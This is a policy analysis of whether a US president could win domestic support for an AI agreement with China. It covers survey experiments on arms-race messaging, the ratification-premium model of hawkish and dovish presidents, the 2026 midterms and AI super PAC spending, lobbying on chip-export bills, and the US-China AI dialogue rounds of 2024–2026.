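Zhang and Dafoe also tested whether messages could change these views. They told all participants that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning, then randomly assigned each to receive one of three short news articles or, as a control, none.

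| Article | Person quoted | Military investment | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationalist: invest heavily to stay ahead of China | A senior National Security Council official | No clear change | No clear change |
| War risk: the race could lead to a catastrophic war | Elon Musk | Agreement fell by 27% | No clear change |
| Common humanity: the same warning, plus a call to use AI for everyone's good | Stephen Hawking | No clear change | No clear change |

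The 27 per cent figure probably measures a change in how strongly people agreed on average, rather than in how many agreed. The war-risk article reduced support for an arms race but did not clearly increase support for working with China. A president who gave the same warning might weaken support for a military build-up but still have to persuade people to support the agreement itself.

Hawking's article had no clear effect, which is odd because it contained the same warning about war. Perhaps readers trusted Musk more on technology, or the appeal to humanity distracted them from the danger. The difference may also be due to luck. Three articles and two statements make six comparisons, and even if no article had any real effect, there would be roughly a one in four chance that at least one comparison looked significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

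The nationalist article may have failed because everyone, including the control group, had already read about an arms race. To measure the full effect of race framing, the researchers would have needed a group that read nothing about a race. War was also a more familiar danger than AI. According to GovAI's *Appendix C*, people in the same survey put the likelihood of conflict between major countries at 60 per cent on average, and of harmful consequences from AI at 45 per cent.

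This research was done more than four years before ChatGPT was released. Few respondents had used anything like today's AI, and the US government had not yet restricted chip sales to China. Musk has since become much more partisan, so a warning from him would now probably divide people by party.

### Experiments since 2018

No published study seems to have repeated the 2018 experiment. When America's New Majority Project tested a warning about China, it asked the same people the same question twice. The test had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of the message from the effect of hearing the question again.

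The best recent experiment, reported in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg 2026), is about AI rules in general. In December 2025, the researchers showed pairs of hypothetical proposals to 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,012 Americans. Each proposal favoured either safety or innovation, put either governments or technology companies in charge, and worked either nationally or internationally. The researchers varied these features at random and asked people which proposal they preferred, to estimate how much each feature mattered.

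Across the seven countries, people chose proposals that favoured safety 12 percentage points more often than those that favoured innovation. The differences on the other two features were about a quarter as large. Americans were among the keenest on safety and preferred government to company control. They had no clear preference between national and international rules, whereas Chinese respondents preferred national rules.

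This is mildly encouraging for a president, because Americans did not seem to object to a rule just because it was international. But the proposals did not specify an agreement with China, and no party was behind them. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports an ordinary survey that did mention China. Respondents thought American dominance in AI was very important and strongly disliked the idea of Chinese dominance, but they preferred multinational bodies and public-private partnerships for governing AI. Many may have been imagining a body of friendly countries.

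*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States and China, casts some doubt on whether warnings about AI reduce support for using it in war. People who saw more risk in AI were more supportive of military AI, the opposite of what the researchers expected. This is only a correlation, and those people may have wanted their own army to have such a dangerous technology before an enemy did. The finding is compatible with the 2018 result, because a warning that an arms race will cause a war is different from a warning that AI is dangerous.

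Nobody appears to have run an experiment that varied whether an AI agreement with China included inspections, or which country moved first. Experiments about tariffs provide some evidence on reciprocity. Americans approved less of their own government's opening concession when China gave back only half as much, and about as little as when China gave back nothing. If AI is similar, an American president who limited AI first and got a partial limit in return could expect little credit. But it is much harder to tell whether two countries have limited their AI equally than to compare two tariff cuts in dollars.

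### Why a hawk finds it easier to make a deal

President Richard Nixon, a lifelong anti-communist, visited China in 1972, and people have said ever since that only Nixon could have done it. In *The Ratification Premium*, Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018) tried to explain why a hawk might have an advantage in making overtures to an adversary, and what a dove could do about it. They used a mathematical model and four case studies of nuclear agreements with Moscow, rather than an experiment.

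In the model, each politician judges their country's military spending by this formula:

U = (1 − m) + g × m / (m + r)

Here m is the share of its resources that the country spends on its military, and r is the share its rival spends. The first term is what remains to use at home, and the fraction m / (m + r) is the country's share of power abroad. The number g measures how much the politician cares about that power, so hawks have a higher g.

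Suppose both countries spend 25 per cent. For a politician with g = 1, U is highest at 25 per cent, so this politician is content. For a politician with g = 0.64, U is highest at 15 per cent. This dove would like to cut spending even if the rival did not, and a treaty is a good excuse to do so.

The rest of the argument follows from that difference:

1. The president knows whether the rival is likely to keep its side of a deal, but most senators do not.
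2. A hawkish president would make cuts only if the rival did too. When a hawk signs, senators can infer that the deal is probably safe.
3. A dovish president might want the cuts anyway, so a dove's signature tells senators very little.
4. If senators approved everything a dove signed, the dove would have no reason to hold back a bad deal. They therefore have to reject some of a dove's deals, including good ones.
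5. The dove can propose smaller cuts, or can persuade a hawkish senator who knows the subject to vouch for the deal.

That senator can ask for something in return, which Kreps and colleagues call the ratification premium. It is usually more military spending in areas that the treaty doesn't cover, because accepting something like a new bridge in the senator's home state would look like selling out national security.

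A hawkish expert's endorsement can inform other senators even if the president made concessions to get it. The expert would demand much more for supporting a dangerous deal than a safe one, so senators who can see the concessions can work out which kind of deal it is.

A more hawkish president isn't always more likely to get an agreement, because one who won't accept even the smallest cuts the rival would agree to will have no deal to send to the Senate.

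### What Carter and Obama had to pay

Kreps and colleagues compared two pairs of agreements, each with one Republican and one Democratic president.

| Agreement | President | Main concessions at home | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I interim agreement, 1972 | Nixon, Republican | Submarine and bomber programmes that his administration wanted anyway | The Senate approved it 88–2 |
| SALT II, 1979 | Carter, Democrat | A rise in defence spending of about 4 per cent, when he had asked for 3 | Carter withdrew it |
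| Moscow Treaty, 2002 | George W. Bush, Republican | Almost none | The Senate approved it unanimously |
| New START, 2010 | Obama, Democrat | $85 billion over ten years to modernise nuclear weapons | The Senate approved it 71–26 |

Carter needed the support of Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat whom other senators trusted on defence. In August 1979 Nunn and two colleagues asked him to raise the defence budget by at least 4 to 5 per cent in real terms. Carter resisted for months before announcing a rise of around 4 per cent on 12 December. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan later that month, after which no extra spending could convince senators that Moscow was trustworthy.

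A president can make large concessions to win over a senator and still fail. Obama first promised $80 billion for nuclear modernisation, then added about $4 billion after Republicans gained seats in the 2010 midterms. His officials contacted Jon Kyl, the Republican whose opinion mattered most, at least thirty times. Kyl still refused to support the treaty, and Obama had to get an endorsement from Bob Corker of Tennessee instead.

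Four cases can't prove that the president's reputation made the difference. Relations with Russia were good in 2002, but by 2010 Russia had invaded Georgia. New START also had a new inspection system for senators to criticise, while the Moscow Treaty relied on an existing one. And Republicans had a partisan reason to deny Obama a success. In the model, partisanship has the same effect as hawkishness, so we can't tell from a senator's vote which of the two caused it.

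Republican and Democratic presidents had similar rates of ratification across all the major nuclear agreements with Moscow since 1945. This fits the argument that doves can make peace but have to give up more to do it, and would be a problem for the theory that only hawks can. Kreps and colleagues expect doves to have to give up even more as the parties move further apart, which gives Democratic presidents another reason to choose executive agreements.

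### Voters and Beijing

The model leaves out voters, but they could reason similarly. Someone who knows nothing about missiles might still think that a president who has always distrusted the enemy would not sign a foolish agreement. Mattes and Weeks (2019), in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, tested this with survey experiments comparing hawkish and dovish leaders, and found that hawks were better placed domestically to begin reconciling with an enemy.

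But the rival country also has to respond. Mattes and Weeks (2022), in *Reacting to the Olive Branch*, argue that a hawk's reputation can hurt abroad, which may offset its advantage at home. Chinese officials might suspect a trick if a president who had spent years denouncing them suddenly offered to limit American AI. A hawk might therefore have to concede more to Beijing than a dove would, though a dove might have to concede more to the Senate.

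### An AI agreement under each party

Neither group of researchers studied AI, so applying their work to it is inference. A president can be dovish on AI by wanting better relations with China or by wanting to slow AI down regardless of what China does. Either would make senators suspicious of an agreement on mutual limits.

Suppose a Republican president who had always been tough on Beijing and wanted American companies to build AI as fast as possible proposed a cap on training in both countries. Senators could reasonably infer that the inspections would work, because otherwise the president would have no reason to accept a cap. Democrats who already want talks might then supply many of the votes.

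Trump only partly fits this description. He is reluctant to add guardrails, so it would be surprising, and therefore informative, if he signed a strict limit. But Democratic leaders already accuse him of being too generous to China, and some Republicans might wonder whether he had agreed to the limit to get a trade deal.

A Democratic president who had campaigned for a pause would have the dove's problem. If Slotkin became president and signed a pause with Xi, for example, senators could not tell from her signature whether China would comply, because she had wanted the United States to pause anyway. Her support for cutting off chip sales might reassure them that she was not soft on China.

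She would probably need someone like Banks or Cotton to vouch for the agreement. They could ask for more money for military AI, but that might fund the systems the agreement was meant to prevent. They could also ask for a permanent chip ban, but Beijing might want chips in return for accepting limits. Money to defend power grids and banks against cyberattacks would be a better concession, because it would make Americans safer even if China kept its word.

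Kreps and colleagues assume that the rival doesn't react to such concessions, and Moscow does not seem to have objected to those that Carter and Obama offered. China might object, though, if the concession were an American military AI programme.

An incident channel would probably pass Banks's test, so senators would not need much reassurance about China, and the president's party should matter much less. For joint control, the premium could be so high that a Democratic president would give up on an agreement.

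### Whose endorsement changes minds

Most people know little about arms control or AI, so they may rely on elite cues, meaning signals from politicians or parties about what to think. Guisinger and Saunders (2016), in *Mapping the Boundaries of Elite Cues*, tested when these cues work. In 2012 they asked about 2,000 Americans nine foreign policy questions, two of them on China. A control group read only basic background on each issue. Three other groups also read the views of experts, who were described simply as experts, as Republicans or as Democrats, depending on the group.

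One question was how Washington should respond to accusations that China was manipulating its currency. The experts in the survey favoured continuing not to retaliate. In the control group, only 13 per cent of Democrats and 8 per cent of Republicans agreed. Every version of the message, including the one with Democratic experts, moved Republicans as well as Democrats towards the experts' view. The published coefficients imply that agreement among Democrats rose to about 36 per cent when the experts had no party label, 29 per cent when they were Democrats and 25 per cent when they were Republicans.

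The results were very different for a cap-and-trade scheme for greenhouse gases, which already divided the parties. Experts without a party label had no clear effect. A Republican endorsement roughly halved the odds that Republicans would oppose the scheme rather than support it, but it cut support among Democrats from about 59 to 47 per cent. Results for the other China question, on moving more military forces towards Asia, were in between. Democratic experts raised support among Democrats from about 38 to 47 per cent, and there was weaker evidence that they made Republicans less favourable.

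An AI agreement with China would probably start out more like the currency question, because many people have no firm opinion on it and majorities in both parties want safety rules. Scientists could persuade people in both parties. Once a president signed an agreement and the other party attacked it, voters might treat it more like cap and trade, and scientists would have less influence. An administration would do well to get respected people from both parties to support the idea before the president makes it a partisan issue.

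Trump's supporters may be a special case. Guisinger's *Trade Policy is Back in the News* (2021) reports an experiment run in 2017, before and after Trump's trip to China. His supporters responded strongly to cues from him but not to accusations that he had flip-flopped on his promise to protect Americans from Chinese competition. He could perhaps reverse himself on AI too without losing them, but people may forgive a change of position on tariffs more easily than one that seems to put their safety at risk.

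Epicenter's *Elite Cues or Social Cues*, on experiments by Joshua Kertzer and Thomas Zeitzoff, reports that Trump's voters care much less than other people about the views of party elites in Washington. Republican senators might therefore struggle to turn these voters against an agreement that Trump had signed. They could have more success against a Democratic president's agreement, because many of Trump's voters would already agree with them.

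Kertzer and Zeitzoff also found that people became more supportive of a policy when they heard that other respondents supported it. The effects of party cues varied greatly from issue to issue. On military alliances, *Elite Cues and Public Attitudes Towards Military Alliances* reports two experiments in which politicians had extensive influence on supporters of their own party, though some people did not change their views. An AI treaty is probably more like an alliance than a tariff, since an AI treaty and an alliance both involve promises about security that voters can't easily check.

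### Nobody fights back in a survey

The biggest weakness of these experiments is that they contain no opposition campaign. People read a paragraph and answer a question a minute later. If a president signed an AI agreement, the public would hear for months that China was cheating, that American companies were losing business and that the president was weak. Two opposing messages might cancel each other out, or the more frightening one might persuade more people. Many such experiments also use vignettes, short imaginary stories that draw attention to the president's reputation, which people might barely notice in a week full of other news.

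The best reply is that the four nuclear agreements did face real opponents, and the Democratic presidents still had to give up much more than the Republican ones. The idea that hawks have an advantage is supported both by these cases, which lack random assignment, and by the experiments, which are less realistic. The 2018 result about war-risk messages has no such historical check, so it deserves less confidence.

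Voters may also hear less of an opposition campaign than the objection assumes. Kreps and colleagues cite a Pew survey from December 2010, just before the Senate voted on New START, in which 83 per cent of Americans had heard little or nothing about the treaty. Its opponents mainly tried to persuade senators. But an AI agreement might get far more attention because so many people use AI. Researchers could test the effect of an opposition campaign by showing some people an attack on the agreement along with the president's case for it, then asking everyone's opinion again a few weeks later.

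## Whether voters' views on AI and China affect Congress

AI was a newly prominent issue in the midterm elections of November 2026. Candidates talked about jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, but there are no reports that the question of an AI agreement with China decided any race. In polls, most Americans say they want caution on AI, and more than half say they would rather cooperate with China than limit its power. Members of Congress can safely ignore these opinions if nobody chooses a candidate because of them.

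### AI in the midterms

Democrats won both houses on 3 November. By mid-November they had 256 House seats to the Republicans' 169 and 55 Senate seats to 44, with a few races undecided, according to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a briefing for companies by the law firm WilmerHale.

Tech Oversight, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, found advertisements about holding those companies to account in 136 races for Congress or governor. It estimates that the advertisements cost about $60 million. From 2020 to 2024, Democrats and their allies had run only two advertisements mentioning Big Tech. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) lists the cost of living, data centres and corruption in Washington as the most common themes of the advertisements. Some candidates also warned about AI's dangers or promised to protect children. China is not among the themes listed.

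Observers disagree about how much AI mattered to the election result. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, wrote that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributed the Democrats' victories at least partly to anxiety about AI and technology. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, cited an NBC exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote.

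The exit poll figure probably overstates AI's influence. Voters can call any number of things a major factor, and someone angry about a power bill would have given the same answer as someone afraid of superintelligence. The local ballot measures are better evidence, because people were voting on the issue itself. Voters decided against data centres in 40 of 41 cases, so they will act on AI when it affects their own town, but an agreement with Xi is much more distant from their daily lives.

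Two sponsors of the chip bills were in competitive races. Bill Huizenga, who sponsored the chip-tracking bill in the House, lost his seat in Michigan. Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, who leads the Senate bill on chipmaking machines, kept his. Outside groups spent $70.5 million on the general election in Nebraska, according to PaidForPolitics' *Nebraska Senate 2026* (2026), but chips do not seem to have motivated much of it. According to White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026), the cryptocurrency industry spent almost $13.5 million against Ricketts's opponent because Ricketts sits on the Banking Committee. One advertisement against Ricketts was about tax breaks for Meta. Nobody has shown that voters rewarded or punished either sponsor for his position on China.

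### What the campaign groups bought

Super PACs are political groups that can spend unlimited money on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Those focused on AI spent $72.3 million, by Gage's count. White's figure of $250 million includes $170 million from the crypto industry.

| Group | Main backers | Aim | Result in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each), and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman ($25 million together) | One light federal law in place of state rules | Lost the three competitive races it picked, and won mostly in safe seats |
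| Public First | Anthropic, which gave $40 million to its nonprofit arm | Binding rules for the leading AI companies | Its Democrats won, and most of its Republicans lost |
| Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance | Democratic donors, technology workers and teachers' unions | To make AI companies' money a liability for candidates | Every candidate they targeted lost |

The pro-industry groups spent $27.9 million, and the other two camps spent $44.4 million between them. In the general election, Leading the Future spent more on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, than on any other candidate. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline". Official filings show $3.2 million spent to support her, while press reports put the figure at $4.8 million. After she lost, Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts"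 (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

Hashim wrote that the safety groups "won big", but a candidate's party seems to have mattered more than AI. Public First backed candidates from both parties, and its Republicans, with the exception of Ricketts, mostly lost like other Republicans. Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance mostly opposed Republicans in a year when Democrats took more than 40 House seats from them. Gage warns that this makes the effect of the groups' money hard to separate from the national swing to Democrats. Money from the safety side also failed in a Democratic primary in New York, where groups linked to Anthropic put $10 million into an effort to elect Alex Bores, Earle (2026) reported in *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*.

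The results may still change how members behave. A senator who expected Leading the Future to end careers has now seen it lose, and Hashim expects members to fear it less. But the group has more than $20 million left and says it will return in 2028.

As far as anyone has reported, none of this money funded a campaign for or against a deal with China. Stan (2026) wrote in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* that the industry groups aim to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them. Leading the Future's supporters believe that regulation helps China, and this serves as an argument against such rules. A mutual limit that really bound Chinese companies would weaken that argument. But it would also restrict the American companies whose investors and executives fund Leading the Future, so these funders would probably find other reasons to oppose it.

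### Lobbying on the chip bills

The companies have lobbied Congress much more directly over chip sales. In September 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which represents American chipmakers, wrote to the leaders of both parties in both chambers to express "serious concerns" about the GAIN AI Act (SIA, 2025). Three days later the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) argued that the act would make it harder to achieve the Trump administration's goal of "promoting U.S. leadership in the AI stack" (ITI, 2025). Negotiators later dropped the act from the defence bill.

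ITI's lobbyist told the Senate Banking Committee that it represents 80 companies (Flynn 2026, *Written Testimony of Mike Flynn*). They include Nvidia, Google and OpenAI. On 3 September 2026, ITI and other business groups asked Congress to remove all three chip bills from the new NDAA. They wrote that the bills would hurt American dominance in world markets, and ITI called the 18-month term in the AI Overwatch Act "an eternity". The groups also argued that chip tracking would make foreign customers distrust American products and, according to Roll Call, that even the appearance of tighter government control would do damage.

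Curi (2026) reported in *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips* that Anthropic supports the three bills and left ITI over the letter. An ITI spokesperson said the group's position reflected a "broad consensus" of its members.

Some companies may also disagree in private with the industry's public position. In March the SIA called the tracking methods in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" (SIA, 2026). But according to a summary by Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review reported in November that Nvidia had privately told Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, that the tracking was technically doable. If so, members have good reason to discount what the industry says in public about feasibility.

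Some of the same companies and executives cite the race with China to oppose both regulation at home and limits on sales to China. For example, OpenAI's president helps to fund Leading the Future, and OpenAI belongs to ITI. Both positions suit companies that want to sell more. They are consistent if winning the race means that most of the world buys American technology, but much harder to reconcile if it means having more powerful AI than China, because selling China chips helps it to catch up.

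Anthropic takes the opposite side on both questions, and it too has commercial interests, since a chip shortage in China would hold back its Chinese competitors. James Andrew Lewis, a former American diplomat quoted by Earle, said that companies benefit from regulation "because it hinders your competitors". Members of Congress therefore can't treat either side as a neutral adviser, though these motives don't show which side is right about chips.

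The conservative groups American Compass, the Foundation for American Innovation and Heritage Action wrote to House Speaker Mike Johnson and Majority Leader Steve Scalise, asking them to include all three bills in the final defence bill. Semafor, which published the letter, reported that the White House opposed the bills. Curi reported that the White House had given senators technical help with the text. An administration may do this for a bill it dislikes but expects to pass.

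Industry has had little success in public votes on chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved all three bills by large majorities despite the companies' objections. Industry got the GAIN AI Act removed in closed negotiations between the House and Senate, where a few leaders could drop a clause without anyone having to vote against it.

### Do members know what voters think?

Members of Congress who want to follow public opinion may misjudge it. For *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (2018), David Broockman and Christopher Skovron surveyed 3,765 politicians about their constituents' views on nine issues and compared the answers with estimates of actual opinion in each district. In 2014, state politicians from both parties, especially Republicans, greatly overestimated support for conservative policies. One likely cause is that conservative constituents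 contacted their offices more.

If members of Congress make the same mistake about China, they will overestimate voters' hostility to a deal. But the study covered state politicians and domestic issues such as gun control, and nobody seems to have asked members of Congress to estimate their constituents' views on cooperating with China over AI. Members could even underestimate voters' hostility on chips, where the public is at least as strict as the law.

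*Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2019) surveyed senior congressional staff and found that they misjudged opinion in their districts or states. Staff who relied more on business and conservative groups for information misjudged it more. An office that hears about AI mainly from ITI, a technology trade group, could therefore underestimate how many voters want safety rules.

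There is not much evidence that elites and the public differ on China because elites know more. Joshua Kertzer (2022), in *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior*, analysed twelve rounds of foreign policy surveys that covered both groups. He found that many of the gaps came from elites' characteristics, such as education and sex, rather than their expertise. There is hardly a gap on selling China the most advanced AI chips. Of the 45 committee members recorded on AI Overwatch, 42 (93 per cent) voted for it, and 91 per cent of American Compass's respondents did not want to sell China those chips. The two questions are not identical, and neither group is typical, but members clearly aren't defying the public on this issue.

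Congress has held no comparable vote on talks or mutual limits. A member has to guess how voters would react, and may reasonably think about a future opponent's advertisement rather than today's polls. The opponent could easily fit "She voted to let Chinese inspectors into American data centres" into thirty seconds. Voters who have never thought about an agreement can therefore still discourage a member from supporting one. This influence is real but almost impossible to measure, because its only visible result is that no vote takes place.

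### What changes in January 2027

Democrats will control every standing committee when the new Congress meets in January. Bracy notes in *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny* that they will decide which bills get hearings and that their chairs will have subpoena powers. Franzen (2026) writes in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* that they will also have more say in spending talks and can block Trump's nominees in the Senate.

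If the parties follow seniority, as they usually do, Elizabeth Warren will take over the Senate committee responsible for export controls and Maria Cantwell will take over the Commerce Committee. Both signed the September letter asking Trump to negotiate with Xi. In the House, Gregory Meeks of New York, who led the smaller letter about AI diplomacy, would chair Foreign Affairs. John Moolenaar will lose his chair, and his China committee, which is a select committee, will continue only if the House votes to keep it.

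These chairs could be more receptive to talks with China, but they are unlikely to be lenient about chip sales. WilmerHale expects them to question the Commerce Department about how it approved sales to China and whether companies pressured it politically. Democrats have already begun an investigation. The firm also expects questions for companies that host Chinese open-weight models. WilmerHale's *2026 US Midterm Elections and the Impact on Philanthropy and Nonprofits* (2026), a separate briefing for nonprofits and foundations, lists engagement in China as a concern of both parties that will outlast the change of control. A foundation that pays for American and Chinese researchers to meet can expect the scrutiny to continue.

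WilmerHale put investigations first because it was writing for companies that might receive subpoenas. Hashim was more interested in new law. He expects a bill early in 2027 that would require testing and government approval of the most powerful models, though Trump would have to sign it. Such a law would also give a president some of the power needed to carry out a mutual limit with China. The title of Representative Lori Trahan's essay suggests that she reads the election as Hashim does (Trahan, 2026, *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*).

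Democrats may not agree among themselves, however. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) point out in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* that many different kinds of Democrats won, with little consensus on AI. A new senator from Kansas or South Carolina may be willing to regulate OpenAI but much less willing to defend a deal with Xi.

With 55 seats after the election, Democrats still need five Republicans to end debate on a bill and twelve to approve a treaty, if all senators vote. Before the election they had 47 seats and would have needed twenty Republicans for a treaty. Twelve is plausible, since thirteen Republicans voted for New START in 2010, but one of them, Susan Collins of Maine, has just lost her seat. Republicans also have more than enough members in both chambers to sustain any veto by Trump.

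### Where the resistance comes from

Most of the resistance in Congress to selling chips to China comes from members' own convictions. Both parties supported the bills, even though the richest companies in the industry lobbied for sales and members saw no sign in the midterms that voters were paying attention. Public opinion makes this position politically safe, and the conservative groups help, but there is little evidence that either created it. Organised interests have mainly pushed for sales, and they have sometimes won.

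Voters' general preference for caution gives a president some room to offer China mutual limits on AI. Doubts about Chinese cheating come from members of Congress such as Jim Banks, who has explained his in detail. Companies that oppose regulation at home would have good reason to join the China hawks in opposing a binding deal. Of these groups, voters probably constrain a president least today. That could change quickly if a president signed a deal, because the companies and the hawks would then have both a reason and the money to make voters care.

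## US-China AI talks from 2024 to 2026 and how Congress responded

Since May 2024 the American and Chinese governments have held five main rounds of talks about AI, two under Joe Biden and three under Donald Trump. Members of Congress attacked both presidents over their dealings with China during this time, but there is no sign that they tried to stop the AI talks. Few members had a reason to try, because the offers were small.

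| Round | What came out of it on AI | Kind of offer | Legal form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | One meeting of officials about AI's risks | Contact | None needed |
| Lima, November 2024 | A promise that humans will control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Mutual limit, without checks | Political understanding, announced by both governments |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Discussion; the formal dialogue came in September | Contact | None needed |
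| Washington, September 2026 | The SI Dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | Contact, perhaps leading to shared safety work | Political understanding, in two separate statements |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | By Scott Bessent's account, a promise to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI | Mutual limit, without checks | Spoken understanding |

### Two rounds under Biden

Biden and Xi agreed to start government talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023, and officials from the two countries met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans said beforehand that their controls on technology exports were not up for negotiation and that they did not want to do technical work with China. At the meeting they raised China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese complained about American restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round while Biden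 was president.

Biden had therefore left out the issues Congress was most likely to fight over. Members were paying attention to AI and China that month. Eight days after the Geneva talks, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted overwhelmingly for a bill to make it easier to restrict exports of AI models, though it never became law. The committee took no such step against the talks.

Biden got more from his last meeting with Xi, in Lima on 16 November 2024. Both governments announced afterwards that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither can check whether the other is complying, but Biden gave up nothing because the United States had already made the same commitment with Britain and France in 2022.

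The Lima promise easily passes Jim Banks's test of whether the United States would want a policy even if China cheated, because Congress evidently did want it. In 2023 a group of Democrats and one Republican, Ken Buck, proposed banning AI from launching nuclear weapons. The defence act Congress passed a month after Lima made it American policy that AI should not weaken the role of humans in carrying out a president's nuclear orders.

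Members of Congress fought Biden's renewal of the science agreement with China in the same few weeks that they ignored the Lima agreement. Perhaps they ignored Lima because he was about to leave office, but they were still willing to attack him over a deal they disliked enough.

### From Beijing to Washington

Trump went to Beijing in May 2026, the first visit by an American president since 2017. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented the results as deals for American workers, farmers and industry. Senate Democrats complained that the trip had achieved too little, while Banks thought it appropriate for Trump to discuss AI there as long as he avoided a grand bargain. The Straits Times reported that Nvidia's Jensen Huang attended both the Beijing summit and the later one in Washington. His presence helps to explain why Democrats kept talking about chips.

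The first formal session on AI under Trump took place in September, the weekend before Xi came to Washington, during trade talks between Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng. China's commerce ministry called the session the first dialogue on AI within those talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Diplomats and security officials had run the Geneva meeting, whereas the 2026 talks grew out of bargaining over tariffs and farm goods. This gives members of Congress more reason to suspect that Trump might trade chips for something unrelated to AI.

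Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026) reported that the planned dialogue would include an emergency hotline and that the two sides hoped to agree on the main risks, such as AI agents that escape human control. The Americans proposed an alert system for incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

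The White House announced the results on 25 September in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on Xi's visit, and the Chinese government published its own text the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The two texts are nearly identical, and both say the countries will "exchange views on risks and benefits" and set up a channel for incidents. But the White House wrote that the countries had "established" a Super Intelligence Dialogue and would hold the next exchange "by" November, while the Chinese government wrote that they agreed on "the establishment" of an AI Dialogue, with the next exchange "in" November.

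The White House also announced that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese government was still calling it AI a day later. This suggests that the two sides had not settled on a single text. Three researchers at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit, noted that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*).

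The two governments agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing military crises and communicating during them, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). So a general refusal by Trump and Xi to sign agreements does not explain the lack of a signed AI document.

### What each side wanted from the next round

Within days, Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, wrote that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and that the United States rejected "a globalist scheme of control", Stan reported. The United States had also asked the G20, a group of large economies, not to govern AI.

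The Chinese side had a more demanding agenda, at least according to Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to Chinese state television. In 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, it reported that a person involved in the Chinese negotiations had blamed a lack of time for the thin results in September, and that the two countries planned to take up specifics in November. It listed three subjects:

- A shared way of classifying AI risks, including what counts as a serious loss of control.
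- Rules for the incident channel, covering what each side must report, how quickly, which information it must share and what happens if it doesn't.
- A place for AI in wider exchanges between the two countries, with a full role for China and more attention to other countries' views.

The first two would turn the channel from a phone line into something closer to an obligation. American officials could agree to the first without giving up much, since the channel is of little use if the two sides disagree about what an emergency is. The third is close to what Kratsios had ruled out. We can't know from a commentary account what Chinese negotiators would sign, but it is some evidence that Beijing was not asking for less than Washington.

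Yuyuan Tantian also interviewed Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, who said that federal cooperation might be slow and that California could go first. This would bypass the White House but not necessarily Congress, because the Constitution forbids states to make agreements with foreign powers without Congress's consent. States do sign non-binding memoranda with foreign governments without that consent, and California could probably exchange safety methods with a Chinese city under one.

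### The Senate clash over Xi's visit

Senators argued about the September summit while Xi was still in Washington. Steve Daines, a Montana Republican, praised Trump and Xi for working together constructively and called the relationship "too big to fail". He supported talks while also treating AI as a race, saying that the best US models were more capable than China's but that the United States lagged in using AI, and that "it's very important that we continue to lead".

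Ron Wyden of Oregon, the senior Democrat on the Finance Committee, accused Trump of "giving away the store to China". He cited farm goods that China had promised to buy and rare-earth minerals that it was withholding from American manufacturers. Jeff Merkley, also an Oregon Democrat, was angry that Republicans had blocked his resolution condemning China's intimidation of critics abroad. It had supporters in both parties and had already passed a committee.

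IANS's *Trump-Xi summit triggers US Senate clash* (2026), which reported these remarks, quotes no senator who objected to the AI dialogue, though Wyden and Merkley had plenty of opportunity to attack it. The seventeen senators' letter shows that the Democrats who focused on AI that week wanted more dialogue.

Ten senators from both parties, including the Republicans Ted Cruz, Roger Wicker and Tim Scott, also asked Trump to press Xi to release detained pastors and members of religious minorities. The senators wanted Trump to use his meeting with Xi, which suggests they did not oppose all contact.

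Republicans did not want the resolution to pass while Xi was visiting for Trump's summit, so they blocked it even though it would have had no legal force. A Democratic president who hosted Xi could not count on the same help. Republicans may therefore tolerate the AI talks partly because Trump is the president holding them.

### Whether the dialogue has met

It is unclear whether the SI Dialogue has met since September. Both governments promised a November round, and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) repeated the date. On 10 November, Bessent told an audience in New York that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected it to cover testing and ways of "keeping human judgment firmly in command". A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that nobody had said publicly who would staff the incident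 channel or what would happen after an alert.

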